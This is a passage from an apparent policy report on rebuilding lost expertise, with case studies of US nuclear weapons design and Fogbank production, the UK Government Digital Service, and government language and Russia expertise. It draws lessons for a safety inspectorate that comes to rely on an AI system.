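But the experiment left out engineering and fabrication, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had the laboratories and factories it would need. Such practical work caused most of the trouble in the real programmes. Frank thought that knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on than blueprints.

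The physicists were also unusually able. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers, and they reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in published work. Censors have removed the details, so we can't tell whether the leaks helped them.

A real government might have finished sooner. The physicists chose the harder of two possible approaches partly because they found it more interesting, and two reviewers pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

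A safety review is mostly work on paper, so the experiment may be more relevant to an inspectorate than to a weapons programme. An inspectorate could run a small version by giving the standards, the textbooks and an old case with known faults to two engineers who had never done a review, and forbidding its reviewers to help. If the engineers found most of the faults, the written material would probably be good enough to rebuild from. If they didn't, the inspectorate would learn what its files leave out while it still had people who could fill the gaps.

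It would have to do this before its last good reviewer left. Dobson and Selden did not know whether their design would work until Frank told them, and he could judge it only because he had spent years designing weapons.

### Expertise without testing

American designers had already been through one pause in testing, a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during this time the laboratories relied more on computer programs and trusted them more, particularly after some senior people left. One said of the programs that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

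When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons. The result cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. The laboratories later understood that problem well, but they had not found it by running their programs.

This is probably the closest parallel in nuclear history to an inspectorate that relies on AI. The laboratories became overconfident within three years, while they still employed many experienced designers, and they discovered their error only because they could run a test. An inspectorate could run an equivalent test by having people review a sample of cases without seeing the AI system's conclusions. However, the account of the moratorium comes from people recalling events about 30 years later, and some of them wanted testing to continue.

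The United States stopped testing again in the early 1990s. In 1993, 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future, and several worried about the decline of designers' judgement. One feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". This suggests that an organisation can't tell whether it has lost expertise by asking its staff how confident they feel.

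Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied designers at Livermore, found that training took longer after testing ended. This would make sense if designers learned by taking a weapon from idea to test and finding out whether they had been right. Without tests, they could still work on simulations and smaller experiments, but they had fewer chances to discover their own mistakes.

Longer training can greatly slow a recovery. In the worked example with one trainee per expert, the inspectorate needs 18.5 years to reach full strength if training takes four years, about 26 years if it takes five, and about 36 years if it takes six. Recovery slows because each generation takes longer to qualify and more of the existing experts leave in the meantime. An inspectorate that gave all its live cases to an AI system could lengthen training by leaving its trainees too little to practise on.

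Benjamin Sims replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007 with a more hopeful account. Sims argued that weapons knowledge is spread across many specialties and changes form over time, so it does not simply vanish when a generation of designers retires. Transactional knowledge, the working relations between those specialties, matters most, and staff relearned part of it on a new design project.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews include an example of this kind of knowledge. Weapons parts often picked up small nicks and scratches during manufacture, and the factories had to ask the designers whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore dealt with about 150 to 200 of these queries a month for each weapon system. To answer them, a designer needed to know how the part worked, how the factory made it, and what the factory's staff tended to worry about.

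If Sims is right, losing one group of experts is less disastrous than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest, because the other groups still know much of what it did and can help to train its successors. But recruits who learn only their own specialism will not replace everything that was lost. An inspectorate would have to have its structural engineers, seismologists and other specialists work through whole reviews together, starting with old cases. That is hard if it recruits one specialism at a time.

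The laboratories' knowledge changed form after testing stopped, because they put much more of their effort into simulation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group sceptical of plans for new warheads, wrote in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) that the United States by then knew more about its warheads than when it was testing them. That could be true even if designers' judgement had declined, because understanding existing warheads and designing new ones are different skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still treats losing expertise as a problem, and devoted a magazine issue to how it preserves and passes on its weapons knowledge.

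### Fogbank

The US government uses Fogbank in some of its nuclear warheads but will not disclose what it is or does. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. The plant closed in the 1990s, and workers later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. By 2000 almost all the staff who understood the process had gone, so the government lost this expertise in only about ten years.

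In 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks to the refurbishment. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case both failed.

NNSA did not carry out the plan properly. It used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads and resumed the work only in 2004. Staff learned from even this limited practice that certain techniques significantly affected the quality of the product. The new plant was due to start in March 2005 but opened about a year late. The schedule had been unrealistic, officials and the contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over construction.

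NNSA also dropped the substitute material in 2000. The laboratories' computer models were not yet good enough to show that the substitute would perform like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. GAO reports that NNSA was also confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. But NNSA had already warned, in its review of an earlier refurbishment, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

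In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches from the new plant. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, but it still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The Navy had to postpone the switch to refurbished warheads by a year and replace ageing parts in the old ones.

The problem cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping a warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. More than two-thirds of the money therefore went to insuring against further failure and keeping the plant waiting. Similarly, an inspectorate that budgeted only for retraining its reviewers would leave out the cost of delays to companies waiting for a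 decision.

NNSA announced in 2009 that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. How long the rebuilding took depends on which starting date is used.

| Starting point | Time until successful production |
| --- | --- |
| NNSA identifies the risk, 2000 | About 8 years |
| The new plant opens, about March 2006 | About 2 years |
| The final batches fail, March 2007 | About 1 year |

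The middle figure is the best estimate of how long relearning the process took, and it almost exactly matches the two years NNSA had allowed. This does not prove that the original estimate was right, because staff had already practised in the pilot plant and the last year included an emergency effort that an ordinary programme would not have had.

Success is also hard to judge. NNSA says the new Fogbank meets its design requirements and is at least as good as the old. But the Navy had valued the old material for its record in nuclear tests, and the United States stopped testing before anyone made the new batches. Confidence in the new material has to come from other evidence and from the judgement of the people who assess it.

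### Lost knowledge or bad management

In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said it had faced the normal difficulties of starting to make a complex material, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* also denied that the agency had lost crucial skills, but called keeping experienced scientists and training new ones "an ongoing concern".

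NNSA could have had the recipe for Fogbank and still have lost the knowledge needed to make it. The laser builders whom Collins studied had circuit diagrams, but the diagrams did not contain everything they needed to know. The Los Angeles Times reported that engineers had repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank over several years. In 2009, Los Alamos published an article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

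Others blamed NNSA's managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded from GAO's findings that poor planning and incompetence had mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce or modern facilities. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* went further and argued that Fogbank had needed only some renewed emphasis.

Everyone in this argument except the auditors had something to gain from it. NNSA wanted to look competent. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, supporters of new warheads had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the United States could not keep refurbishing old ones. Opponents of new warheads therefore had a reason to describe the loss as a management failure that the government could easily fix.

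GAO's evidence supports parts of both explanations. GAO found that NNSA had lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. It also noted that the one-year delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the warhead's one-year delay, and concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following its own plan.

The delay probably needed both the loss of expertise and the bad management that left NNSA too little time to relearn it. If the original staff had still been there, the plant might not have needed two years of trial production, and opening it late would have done less harm. If the plant had opened on time, staff would probably have discovered the bad batches about a year earlier, leaving time to fix them before September 2007.

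The earlier refurbishment of another warhead, the W87, followed a similar pattern, running about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. GAO found in 2000 that the difficulty of restarting an atrophied production complex and training technicians contributed directly to the delay, but it also criticised the programme's management and unclear leadership. The two cases suggest that an organisation weak enough to lose its expertise may also be poor at managing the recovery, but both come from one agency, so they can't show how common this is elsewhere.

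### Missing facilities

Rebuild times for manufacturing, including Fogbank's, don't apply directly to an inspectorate. Much of Fogbank's eight years went on planning and building a plant, and new staff could not practise at full scale until it opened. The plant was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, so the people building it were also out of practice.

Delays in producing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, also can't be used to measure how quickly people relearn a skill, because even trained staff would have to wait for somewhere to work. In later notes on its recommendations, GAO listed pits among the many components for which NNSA was still having trouble building or modernising facilities. The managers of one warhead programme and of the plutonium programme signed an agreement requiring quarterly reports on pit production. GAO thought this would make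 problems more visible but would not guarantee that the pits arrived on time.

An inspectorate doesn't need a factory, so it should be able to start practising much sooner. But it needs the calculation software that its reviewers used before the AI system arrived, and case files that people can work from. If it let the software licences lapse, or stored its evidence so that only the AI system could search it, its reviewers would have to wait for replacements before they could start.

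## Rebuilding digital capacity in the UK government

When the Fogbank plant closed, production stopped. The British government's loss of much of its computing expertise was less visible, because contractors kept the systems running after the civil servants who understood them had left. An inspectorate that relied on an AI supplier would be in much the same position. It would keep receiving finished reviews, so it could go for years without finding out whether its own staff could still conduct a review themselves.

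In 2011 the government set up a central team, the Government Digital Service (GDS), to rebuild some of this expertise. GDS launched a new national website within two years, but more than a decade later departments still depended heavily on contractors.

### How outsourcing removed the ability to judge suppliers

In July 2011 a committee of MPs published a report on government IT titled "A recipe for rip-offs". The committee blamed a lack of in-house skills and too much reliance on large contractors for systems that were often late, over budget and unfit for purpose (UK Parliament, *MPs publish report on Government and IT*, 2011).

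Outsourcing had caused much of the skills shortage. When departments contracted out their IT, many of the civil servants who ran it moved to the suppliers and took their knowledge, skills and professional networks with them. Comms Business's *SMEs could save government millions in IT projects* reports the committee's conclusion that the government no longer knew enough about its own systems. An outsourcing contract can move a whole team to the supplier on the day it starts, whereas Fogbank's experts left gradually over about ten years.

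The expertise still existed, because the people who had moved to the suppliers were still practising, and the government could in principle hire them back. An inspectorate that handed its reviews over to an AI system would have no such practitioners at its supplier to hire.

The government had also lost the ability to supervise its suppliers. *Skills shortage blamed on outsourcing* (Tontsi, 2011) reports what David Clarke told the committee in March 2011. He said the government's proper role in big projects was to set a standard and monitor whether the supplier met it. It couldn't do this "because the skills are not there", so the companies took the lead and "then self-interest takes over". An inspectorate might plan to keep only enough engineers to check the AI system's work. Clarke's evidence suggests that they would need to be very good, because people who can't do a job usually can't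 tell whether somebody else has done it well.

Some of the committee's evidence was weak. Its chair, Bernard Jenkin, said that by some accounts the government paid seven to ten times the standard commercial rate, but he did not name the sources. In *Excerpts from report on GovIT*, the blogger Tony Collins (2011) pointed out that parliamentary committees compete for media attention. He also reported that an industry analyst found the summary sensationalist, though she admitted she had not read the full report carefully. The finding about missing skills is more credible than the one about prices because a much larger government survey found similar problems in 2025.

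### What the Government Digital Service built

GDS started in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. It hired designers and software developers from outside the civil service, so it did not have to spend years training its own. It also set standards for new online services and used central controls on IT spending to challenge departments' plans. These controls gave a small team some influence over projects it had no time to run.

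Its best-known product is GOV.UK, a single website for government information and services. It opened in 2012 and had replaced 1,882 separate websites within three years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025).

This was much faster than the FAA's replacement of its controllers, probably for three reasons. As with the agriculture agencies' economists, other employers were already training the people GDS needed. The old websites could stay up until their replacements were ready, so GDS did not have to rebuild and keep a service going with the same few people. It is also fairly easy to tell whether a web page works. An inspectorate recovering from AI dependence would have few of these advantages, so it would probably need more than GDS's two years to build a good review team.

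A publishing website was also one of the easier parts of the job. Many public services still have what the review calls a "digital veneer", a modern website in front of slow manual work. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but staff then retype the information into several old computer systems. Replacing those systems requires people who understand both the software and the benefit rules, and many of them work in departments or for their suppliers.

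### How GDS lost leaders and powers

GDS had a powerful supporter in Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, who stepped down in 2015. Four years later, another committee of MPs found that digital government had lost momentum since he left. According to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government*, the committee thought that political leadership had been lacking, GDS's role had become unclear and GDS had too little authority to make departments change.

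GDS lost formal powers as well. Theresa May, prime minister from 2016 to 2019, moved responsibility for data policy and data sharing to the culture department, according to ITPro's *Prime minister strips government data function from GDS*. In 2021 the government created the Central Digital and Data Office from parts of GDS and gave it the spending controls, so the people who built shared services no longer held them.

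GDS could still build digital services. It went on to develop One Login, a single account for proving identity online, to replace 44 sign-in methods. By March 2026, 13.2 million people had used it to prove their identity, according to minister Ian Murray (2026) in *Electronic Government*. But GDS had lost influence over other departments' projects, and hiring more developers would not have restored that influence.

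The same could happen to a central team of expert reviewers. If inspectorates could ignore its advice, the team might do excellent reviews but have little effect on the inspectorates' reviews.

### What the 2025 review found

The 2025 review is the best measure of how far the wider recovery had gone. It drew on the views of more than 500 leaders at 120 public bodies and on data about spending and staff. The government elected in 2024 commissioned it, so ministers had some reason to welcome bad news about what they had inherited. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the findings, he told MPs that failing to adopt new technology cost taxpayers £45 billion a year (Kyle 2025). In the review, this figure is an estimate of what the public sector could gain by digitising its services as fully as possible, which is much more speculative than a current cost. The review's figures for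 spending and staff are more solid.

The public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology in 2023. The "other suppliers" share in the table is what remains after subtracting the categories the review lists.

| Recipient | Share of digital spending, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent staff | Just under 20% |
| Individual contractors | 12% |
| Managed service providers, which run systems for public bodies | 25% |
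| IT consultants | 19% |
| Other suppliers | About 25% |

The public sector had about 97,000 digital and data staff. Roughly 18% were contractors, who cost an average of £182,000 a year each, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. At those rates, the contractors cost about £3.2 billion a year, and the same number of permanent staff would have cost about £1.1 billion. Replacing the contractors would save less than the difference, because they probably do more of the specialised work and the government would have to pay more to recruit permanent staff with the same skills.

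Public bodies kept paying the higher price partly because limits on staff numbers made it easier to bring in a contractor than to create a permanent post. Managers could also often pay outside firms from capital budgets, which were easier to obtain than money for salaries. Contractors take their knowledge with them when they leave, so the limits saved little money and made expertise harder to rebuild. An inspectorate could have the same problem if its finance ministry agreed to pay for a new AI system but not for more reviewers.

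Removing the limits would not have been enough to fill the posts. About half of the civil service's digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. Technical architects, who design large systems, earned about £30,000 less in the civil service than in the private sector. The gap for software developers was only about £5,000, which suggests that pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring architects than to hiring developers.

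### More digital staff, but few who can manage suppliers

According to the review's summary, about 6% of central government staff are in digital and data roles, double the share in 2021, but its main text gives about 5% for the whole civil service. UKAuthority's *MPs raise alert over Whitehall digital skills shortage* reports an earlier government estimate of 4.5%. The review's benchmarks are 6% for other governments and 8% to 12% for closely regulated private industries.

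These totals, like the FAA's count of controllers, include people who don't do the central job. For every non-technical employee, such as a project manager, the civil service had about two technical staff, such as developers, while the best private companies had four.

The ability to judge suppliers seems to have recovered least. Only 28% of the leaders surveyed thought their organisation had enough people with the skills to monitor suppliers and improve their performance. In 2023, spending with managed service providers exceeded the value of their contracts by more than 50%. Departments changed what they wanted during some of these contracts, so weak supervision does not explain all of the excess.

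MPs found similar problems among the government's buyers. Civil Service World's *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement* reports that only 15 of about 6,000 commercial staff worked full-time on managing technology suppliers. The government planned to staff a new centre for improving its technology buying with just 24 experts, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues*.

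These numbers show that the problem Clarke described had not gone away, although the quality of supervision cannot be compared with 2011 because nobody made the same measurements then. A government can hire thousands of people to build and run systems without hiring enough to manage its contracts. Similarly, an inspectorate could recruit many reviewers and still be unable to evaluate the next AI system it bought.

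### Five causes, only one of them about talent

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified five root causes of the state of digital government:

- **Leadership:** senior managers gain little from making services digital or reliable. Only four central government departments had a digital leader on their executive committee.
- **Structure:** public bodies mostly build and maintain their own systems, and have few ways to buy services from one another.
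- **Measurement:** the government has no consistent figures for quality, cost or risk.
- **Talent:** pay and careers compare badly with the private sector, and limits on staff numbers push work out to contractors.
- **Funding:** new programmes get money more easily than the maintenance of existing systems.

Better recruitment would help with talent and might help a little with leadership, but it would do much less about the rest. This is one reason the mentoring model may be too optimistic for a large public organisation.

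The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency trained people who could do more of the repairs its systems needed, but it could not always pay for the work. From 2015 it moved most of its digital work in-house and set up its own training, from apprenticeships to academic qualifications. All its junior software engineers and business analysts now come through these programmes. But the agency still handled 45,000 letters a day, and it delayed repairs to one of its highest-risk systems because it had to spend the money on an urgent change in the law.

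Leaders also told the review that policy officials and digital specialists did not understand each other's priorities. A senior leader at the environment department said that policy, operational and digital staff all disregarded one another. Hiring alone would not fix this shortage of transactional knowledge.

### The relaunch and the 2026 roadmap

The government published the review in January 2025 together with a plan, *A blueprint for modern digital government*. It also merged GDS with the Central Digital and Data Office, the government's AI incubator and other teams, reversing the split of 2021. It kept the GDS name because people knew it and thought well of it (Government Digital Service, *Same name, new ambitions*, 2025).

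Six or seven digital leaders left around the time of the relaunch, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the government's new digital broom sweep the civil service clean*. Joanna Davinson, the interim chief digital officer, oversaw the new organisation on a nine-month contract and left in September 2025. Civil Service World's *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role* reports that ministers had said they would recruit a permanent successor, but the government then scrapped the post.

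*Our roadmap for modern digital government* (Government Digital Service, 2026) followed in January 2026 and set out how to carry out the plan. One of its targets is for one in ten civil servants to work in technology and digital roles by 2030. How ambitious this is depends on which of the review's two figures is right. If the share was 6% at the start of 2025, it has to grow by about 11% a year, well below its 19% annual growth from 2021. If it was 5%, it has to grow by about 15% a year, slightly faster than its earlier 14%. The government could also get closer to the target by cutting other jobs, without adding any technology or digital staff.

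Dunlop and Rowland of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies the civil service, criticise the roadmap in *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision*. They argue that governments had published much the same vision in 2005 and 2013 but lacked a plan. They call the roadmap a disjointed series of case studies. For example, it promised that a digital identity scheme would help join up services, but the only next step it listed was a public consultation. They recommend moving staff between digital and policy teams and having them work together on particular problems, which would help build the working relationships the teams lack.

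### Progress during 2026

The government met some of the roadmap's commitments on time. In March it launched a scheme to hire technical specialists who had been out of work for at least 18 months. This is a sensible group to recruit from because people relearn skills faster than they first learned them, though it is too early to say how many will stay. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) also says that public bodies now fix serious security weaknesses in their websites in just over a week on average, down from nearly two months.

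The plans most relevant to rebuilding expertise progressed more slowly. The government had promised its first strategy for buying digital technology by March, but in July it was still reviewing the strategy and had no new date. According to *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026), the government had also not yet published its digital workforce strategy but still expected to finish it in 2026.

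The government was also slow to measure its progress. Global Government Forum's *UK government promises digital progress metrics after critical report* records that it agreed to publish measures of its digital progress after the critical committee report of 2019. The 2025 review found no consistent measures, and in spring 2026 the government was still promising to publish a first set. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the roadmap for having no overall measures of delivery. The committee concluded that the government had a vision but no clear plan. It also wanted more of the right people in the public sector, and warned that the government was too comfortable with its dependence on a few large suppliers.

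In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed GDS. GDS moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, its third department in about two years, while the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government argued that the old department had only just got through its own reorganisation and now had to start again. She also noted that GDS had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government is not enough by itself.

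The division of work was still unclear in the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports that the Cabinet Office was supposed to lead on the use of AI across the civil service. But in October the official profile of GDS's director general for digital transformation, *Emily Middleton* (2024), still listed public sector adoption of AI among her responsibilities. The two roles may fit together in practice, but a department that wants help with AI could reasonably be unsure whom to ask. Middleton had by then, however, moved from an interim post to a permanent one, which gave GDS some of the stability it had lacked.

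### A central team and a whole government

The time GDS took to "rebuild" digital expertise depends heavily on whose expertise is meant.

| Result | Date | Years after GDS began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOV.UK opens | 2012 | 1 |
| GOV.UK has replaced 1,882 websites | By 2015 | About 4 |
| Digital staff reach 5% to 6% of central government | By January 2025 | About 14 |
| Digital staff reach 10% of the civil service | Target for 2030 | 19 |
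| Most leaders think they can monitor their suppliers | Not reached by January 2025 | More than 14 |

A government that tried harder might have needed much less than 14 years. UK governments changed their priorities several times, moved the responsible teams and kept rules that favoured contractors, so the later dates do not show how fast people can learn. But such obstacles are normal in public administration, and an inspectorate carrying out a recovery plan would probably face some of them too.

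If several inspectorates had come to depend on the same faulty AI system, the government could start with a central team of reviewers. With good pay, strong political support and enough qualified people to hire, the team might be working within a couple of years. It could re-examine the most dangerous cases, write standards and test new AI systems before anyone bought them. But it would not be able to handle every inspectorate's caseload, and it would know less about each industry than the inspectors who had left. Each inspectorate would still need its own reviewers, with permanent posts and a budget to keep them.

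## Rebuilding language and regional expertise in intelligence agencies

The Government Digital Service could hire developers whom private companies had already trained. But few companies train people to translate intercepted phone calls in Pashto, or to judge whether a Russian troop movement is only an exercise, so governments have to train most of these experts themselves. Intelligence agencies publish little about their staff, so much of the evidence comes from foreign ministries and the armed forces, which need many of the same skills.

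The American and British governments let some of their language and regional expertise decline after the Cold War and later needed it urgently. Once they decided to rebuild, they could open a school or start a training programme within about two years, but the number of people who met the required standard grew much more slowly.

### How long the training takes

The US Foreign Service Institute teaches languages full time to American diplomats and groups them by how hard they are for English speakers to learn. The course lengths in the table come from the U.S. Department of State and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

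| Languages | Length of full-time course |
| --- | --- |
| Spanish, French | 24 to 30 weeks |
| Russian, Dari, Urdu | About 44 weeks |
| Arabic, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean | 88 weeks |

The armed forces have their own school in California, the Defense Language Institute. Its courses last 26 to 64 weeks, according to *DOD Language Training*, a page from the Pentagon's language education office (DLNSEO). DVIDS (2008), a US military news service, gives 64 weeks for the four languages in the table's last row. The military and diplomatic schools may teach different hours per week and aim at different standards, so these figures don't show that soldiers learn faster than diplomats.

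The institute has more than 2,000 instructors for about 3,500 students, or fewer than two students per instructor. That is similar to the ratios in the mentoring model, but a language school can hire native speakers to teach, so it can grow without taking experienced diplomats or analysts away from their work. In this respect, language skills are easier to rebuild than skills in flying or safety reviewing.

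Regional expertise takes longer to build than language skills because an analyst must learn both the language and another subject. Andrew Monaghan, a Russia specialist at the think tank Chatham House, told British MPs that the Foreign Office had very few experts on the Russian economy and even fewer on the Russian military, and that he could count the real experts on Russia's security system on one hand, according to Civil Service World's *FCO's Russian expertise has "disintegrated", MPs warn* (2017). An analyst also has to learn which threats a government tends to carry out. Serious crises are rare, so she may wait years to find out whether her judgement is good, as weapons designers did after testing stopped.

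IBTimes UK's *British expertise on Russia has disintegrated since Cold War, MPs warn* reports that Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need at least a decade to regain its Russia expertise. That is about 12 times the length of the American course in Russian. This is one person's estimate, and think tanks could benefit if the government spent more on understanding Russia. But it is close to the ten years that the weapons laboratories need to train a designer.

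### Arabic, Dari and Pashto after 2001

The United States was short of linguists before the September 2001 attacks. During the 1990s the State Department lost more people than it hired. By 2003 it was meeting its hiring targets but still had gaps in the hardest languages, according to GAO's *State Department*. GAO's *Foreign Languages* (2002) also examined shortages at the Army, the FBI and the Foreign Commercial Service.

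The State Department requires a particular language for some overseas posts. In 2006 GAO found that almost a third of the staff in these posts, and 60% of those in Sana'a, Yemen, did not meet the requirement. GAO recommended that the department evaluate whether its efforts to improve were working, and the department replied with examples of what it was doing. In 2009 GAO still described the shortages as persistent and asked for a strategic plan. According to GAO, the department issued the plan in 2011.

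By 2017 the share of staff below the standard had fallen, but only to just under a quarter. FEDweek, a newsletter for federal employees, reports that the gaps were worst in the bureaus for the Near East, Africa, and South and Central Asia. The gaps had sometimes made it harder for diplomats to decide visa applications or deal with security concerns.

Sixteen years is much longer than any language course, so the time needed to learn can't be the main reason for the shortage. The department may have been asking for more speakers as it trained them, which would make its progress look slower than it was. It also had to choose between leaving an Arabic post empty for nearly two years while someone trained and sending someone who could not yet do the whole job. An inspectorate with a backlog would be under similar pressure to let half-trained reviewers handle live cases.

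In 2009, eight years after the invasion of Afghanistan, the armed forces created Afghanistan-Pakistan Hands (AfPak Hands) to build a group of officers who knew the region and its languages. Members committed to 45 months, including deployments of 12 and 10 months, according to DVIDS. On the second deployment, they could use what they had learned on the first, whereas an ordinary officer might never return to the region.

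The programme started fairly quickly. Military leaders pressed for it in the spring of 2009, and by the time it had a manager in November, its first 70 members were already learning Dari or Pashto. DVIDS's *Bridging the language gap to create a better Afghanistan* describes Air Force major Jeremiah Hammill, who went to Kabul after seven months of combat training and a six-month language course. The State Department allows about ten months for Dari. The programme taught officers the basics and let them learn the rest on the job.

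The major worked with about 41 Afghan staff and engineers, and he said the language had helped him a great deal. Basic conversation could be very useful in that job but would not be enough to translate an intercepted call. The time it takes to rebuild language expertise depends heavily on what the speakers have to do, so the programme's speed is a poor guide to how fast an intelligence agency could train translators.

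The armed services were reluctant to give up good officers, and within about a year of the programme's start Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's most senior military officer, had rebuked all four for not sending their best people. Asian Defense News (2010) reports that he held the service chiefs responsible for officers' promotion prospects, and that the military then began to offer career incentives. In May 2010 the defence secretary ordered the services and the Joint Staff to "institutionalize" the programme, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

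That order did not make the programme permanent. *AFPAK Hands*, by Coleman, Gannon and colleagues, argued in 2015 that the Pentagon still had no long-term plan for preserving what it had built. Membership eventually fell from 200 to about 50. According to Stars and Stripes' *A decadelong program to ‘turn the tide’ in Afghanistan is ending*, the services said they had never expected to staff the programme for ten years, and the Army gave priority to its own new advisory brigades. The Army struggled to recruit and keep experienced soldiers for those brigades too, even with bonuses and better chances of promotion.

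The Afghanistan-Pakistan Hands programme closed on 30 September 2020 (Lawrence, 2020, *US ends Afghanistan-Pakistan Hands military adviser program*), less than 11 months before the Taliban took Kabul. Most accounts of the programme come from its members and supporters, so it is hard to tell how much better its members did than other officers. The staffing problem is clearer. The Joint Staff ran the programme, but each officer's own service decided who went and who got promoted. If inspectorates lent their best people to a central review team, those reviewers might also worry about damaging their careers at home.

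### Britain's Russia expertise

At the height of the Cold War, GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, devoted 70% of its effort to the Soviet bloc. The *Russia Report* (2021), by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, shows how far that share fell. In the table, the figures for MI5, the domestic security service, cover its work on all hostile states, while GCHQ's cover only Russia.

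| Agency | Around 2000 | Lowest figure given | Partial recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI5 | 16% (2001/02) | 3% (2008/09) | 14.5% (2013/14) |
| GCHQ | 16% (2000) | 4% (2006) | 10% (2012) |

The agencies had moved their effort to terrorism, which took up 92% of MI5's work in 2006/07. The committee thought this was understandable a year after suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London. But it treated the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London in 2006 as a clear warning about Russia. GCHQ's effort on Russia stayed at about 10% from 2012 until 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, when it began another significant rise.

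MI5 had grown so much that, with 14.5% of its effort on Russia, it had slightly more people working on the country than during the Cold War. That number had therefore recovered within about five years of the low point. The committee still described the agencies' later increases as a sign of "playing catch-up".

New staff also need sources before they can produce much intelligence. An agency has to find Russian officials with access to secrets, recruit them and keep them safe. The committee gives this as one reason results take a relatively long time, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Russian spies among us*. This is like the wait for the new Fogbank plant, because trained people can't do much until they have something to work with. A safety inspectorate has an advantage because companies have to send it their evidence.

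GCHQ told the committee that it had maintained some essential capabilities and later built on them. It was describing a warm base, a capability kept running at a low level so that it can be expanded later. This probably helped, but GCHQ was defending itself against the charge that it had neglected Russia, and the published report omits the later figures that would show how fast these capabilities grew.

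The Foreign Office seems to have kept less expertise. In February 2015 a House of Lords committee concluded that the department had lost expertise and analytical capacity on Russia. According to UK Parliament's *EU must stand firm on Russia says Lords Committee*, the committee also found that Britain and other EU countries had been unable to interpret events on the ground in the Ukraine crisis. A few days later, the chair of the Commons defence committee told MPs that the country lacked "intelligence and information at every level", as Aston (2015) reported in *UK lacks capacity to effectively tackle Russian threat*.

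In a Lords debate that March (Parallel Parliament, 2015), Lord Tugendhat, who had chaired the inquiry, said that the head of the Foreign Office's Russia desk had at times changed almost every year and that at least one recent head did not speak Russian. Baroness Coussins, another member of the committee, said that people who met the required standard filled only 27% of the diplomatic posts that needed Russian.

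Two years later, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee said that the Foreign Office's Russia expertise had "disintegrated". IBTimes UK reports that six people covered the former Soviet Union apart from the Baltic states. A witness told the committee that a defence ministry department once had about two dozen people studying the Soviet arms industry. Its last full-time specialist on the subject had been in the job for 25 years and had since retired.

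The Foreign Office replied that it had increased its resources on Russia in London and overseas. By November 2025 its staff held almost 100 valid Russian qualifications at C1 or above, according to a minister's answer in *Russia* (Malhotra, 2025). C1 is the second-highest of six levels on the European language scale. Without a matching figure for 2015, this doesn't show how far the recovery had gone.

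In 2017 the Foreign Office had 49 officers with a valid Mandarin pass at C1 or C2. In March 2025 it had 64, according to West (2025), in *China*. The two counts are fairly comparable, and they imply growth of only about 3% a year in a language that the department had called a priority. Both probably understate the number of Mandarin speakers, because they leave out native speakers and people with outside qualifications.

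The exam passes expire after five years, which prevents the department from counting someone who last spoke Russian in 1995 as a current expert. But people who learn a language well can retain much of it for decades, as the study of school Spanish found, so an expired pass is a good reason to offer someone a refresher course. An inspectorate could keep similar records of when each reviewer last completed a manual review.

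### Closing and reopening the Foreign Office's language school

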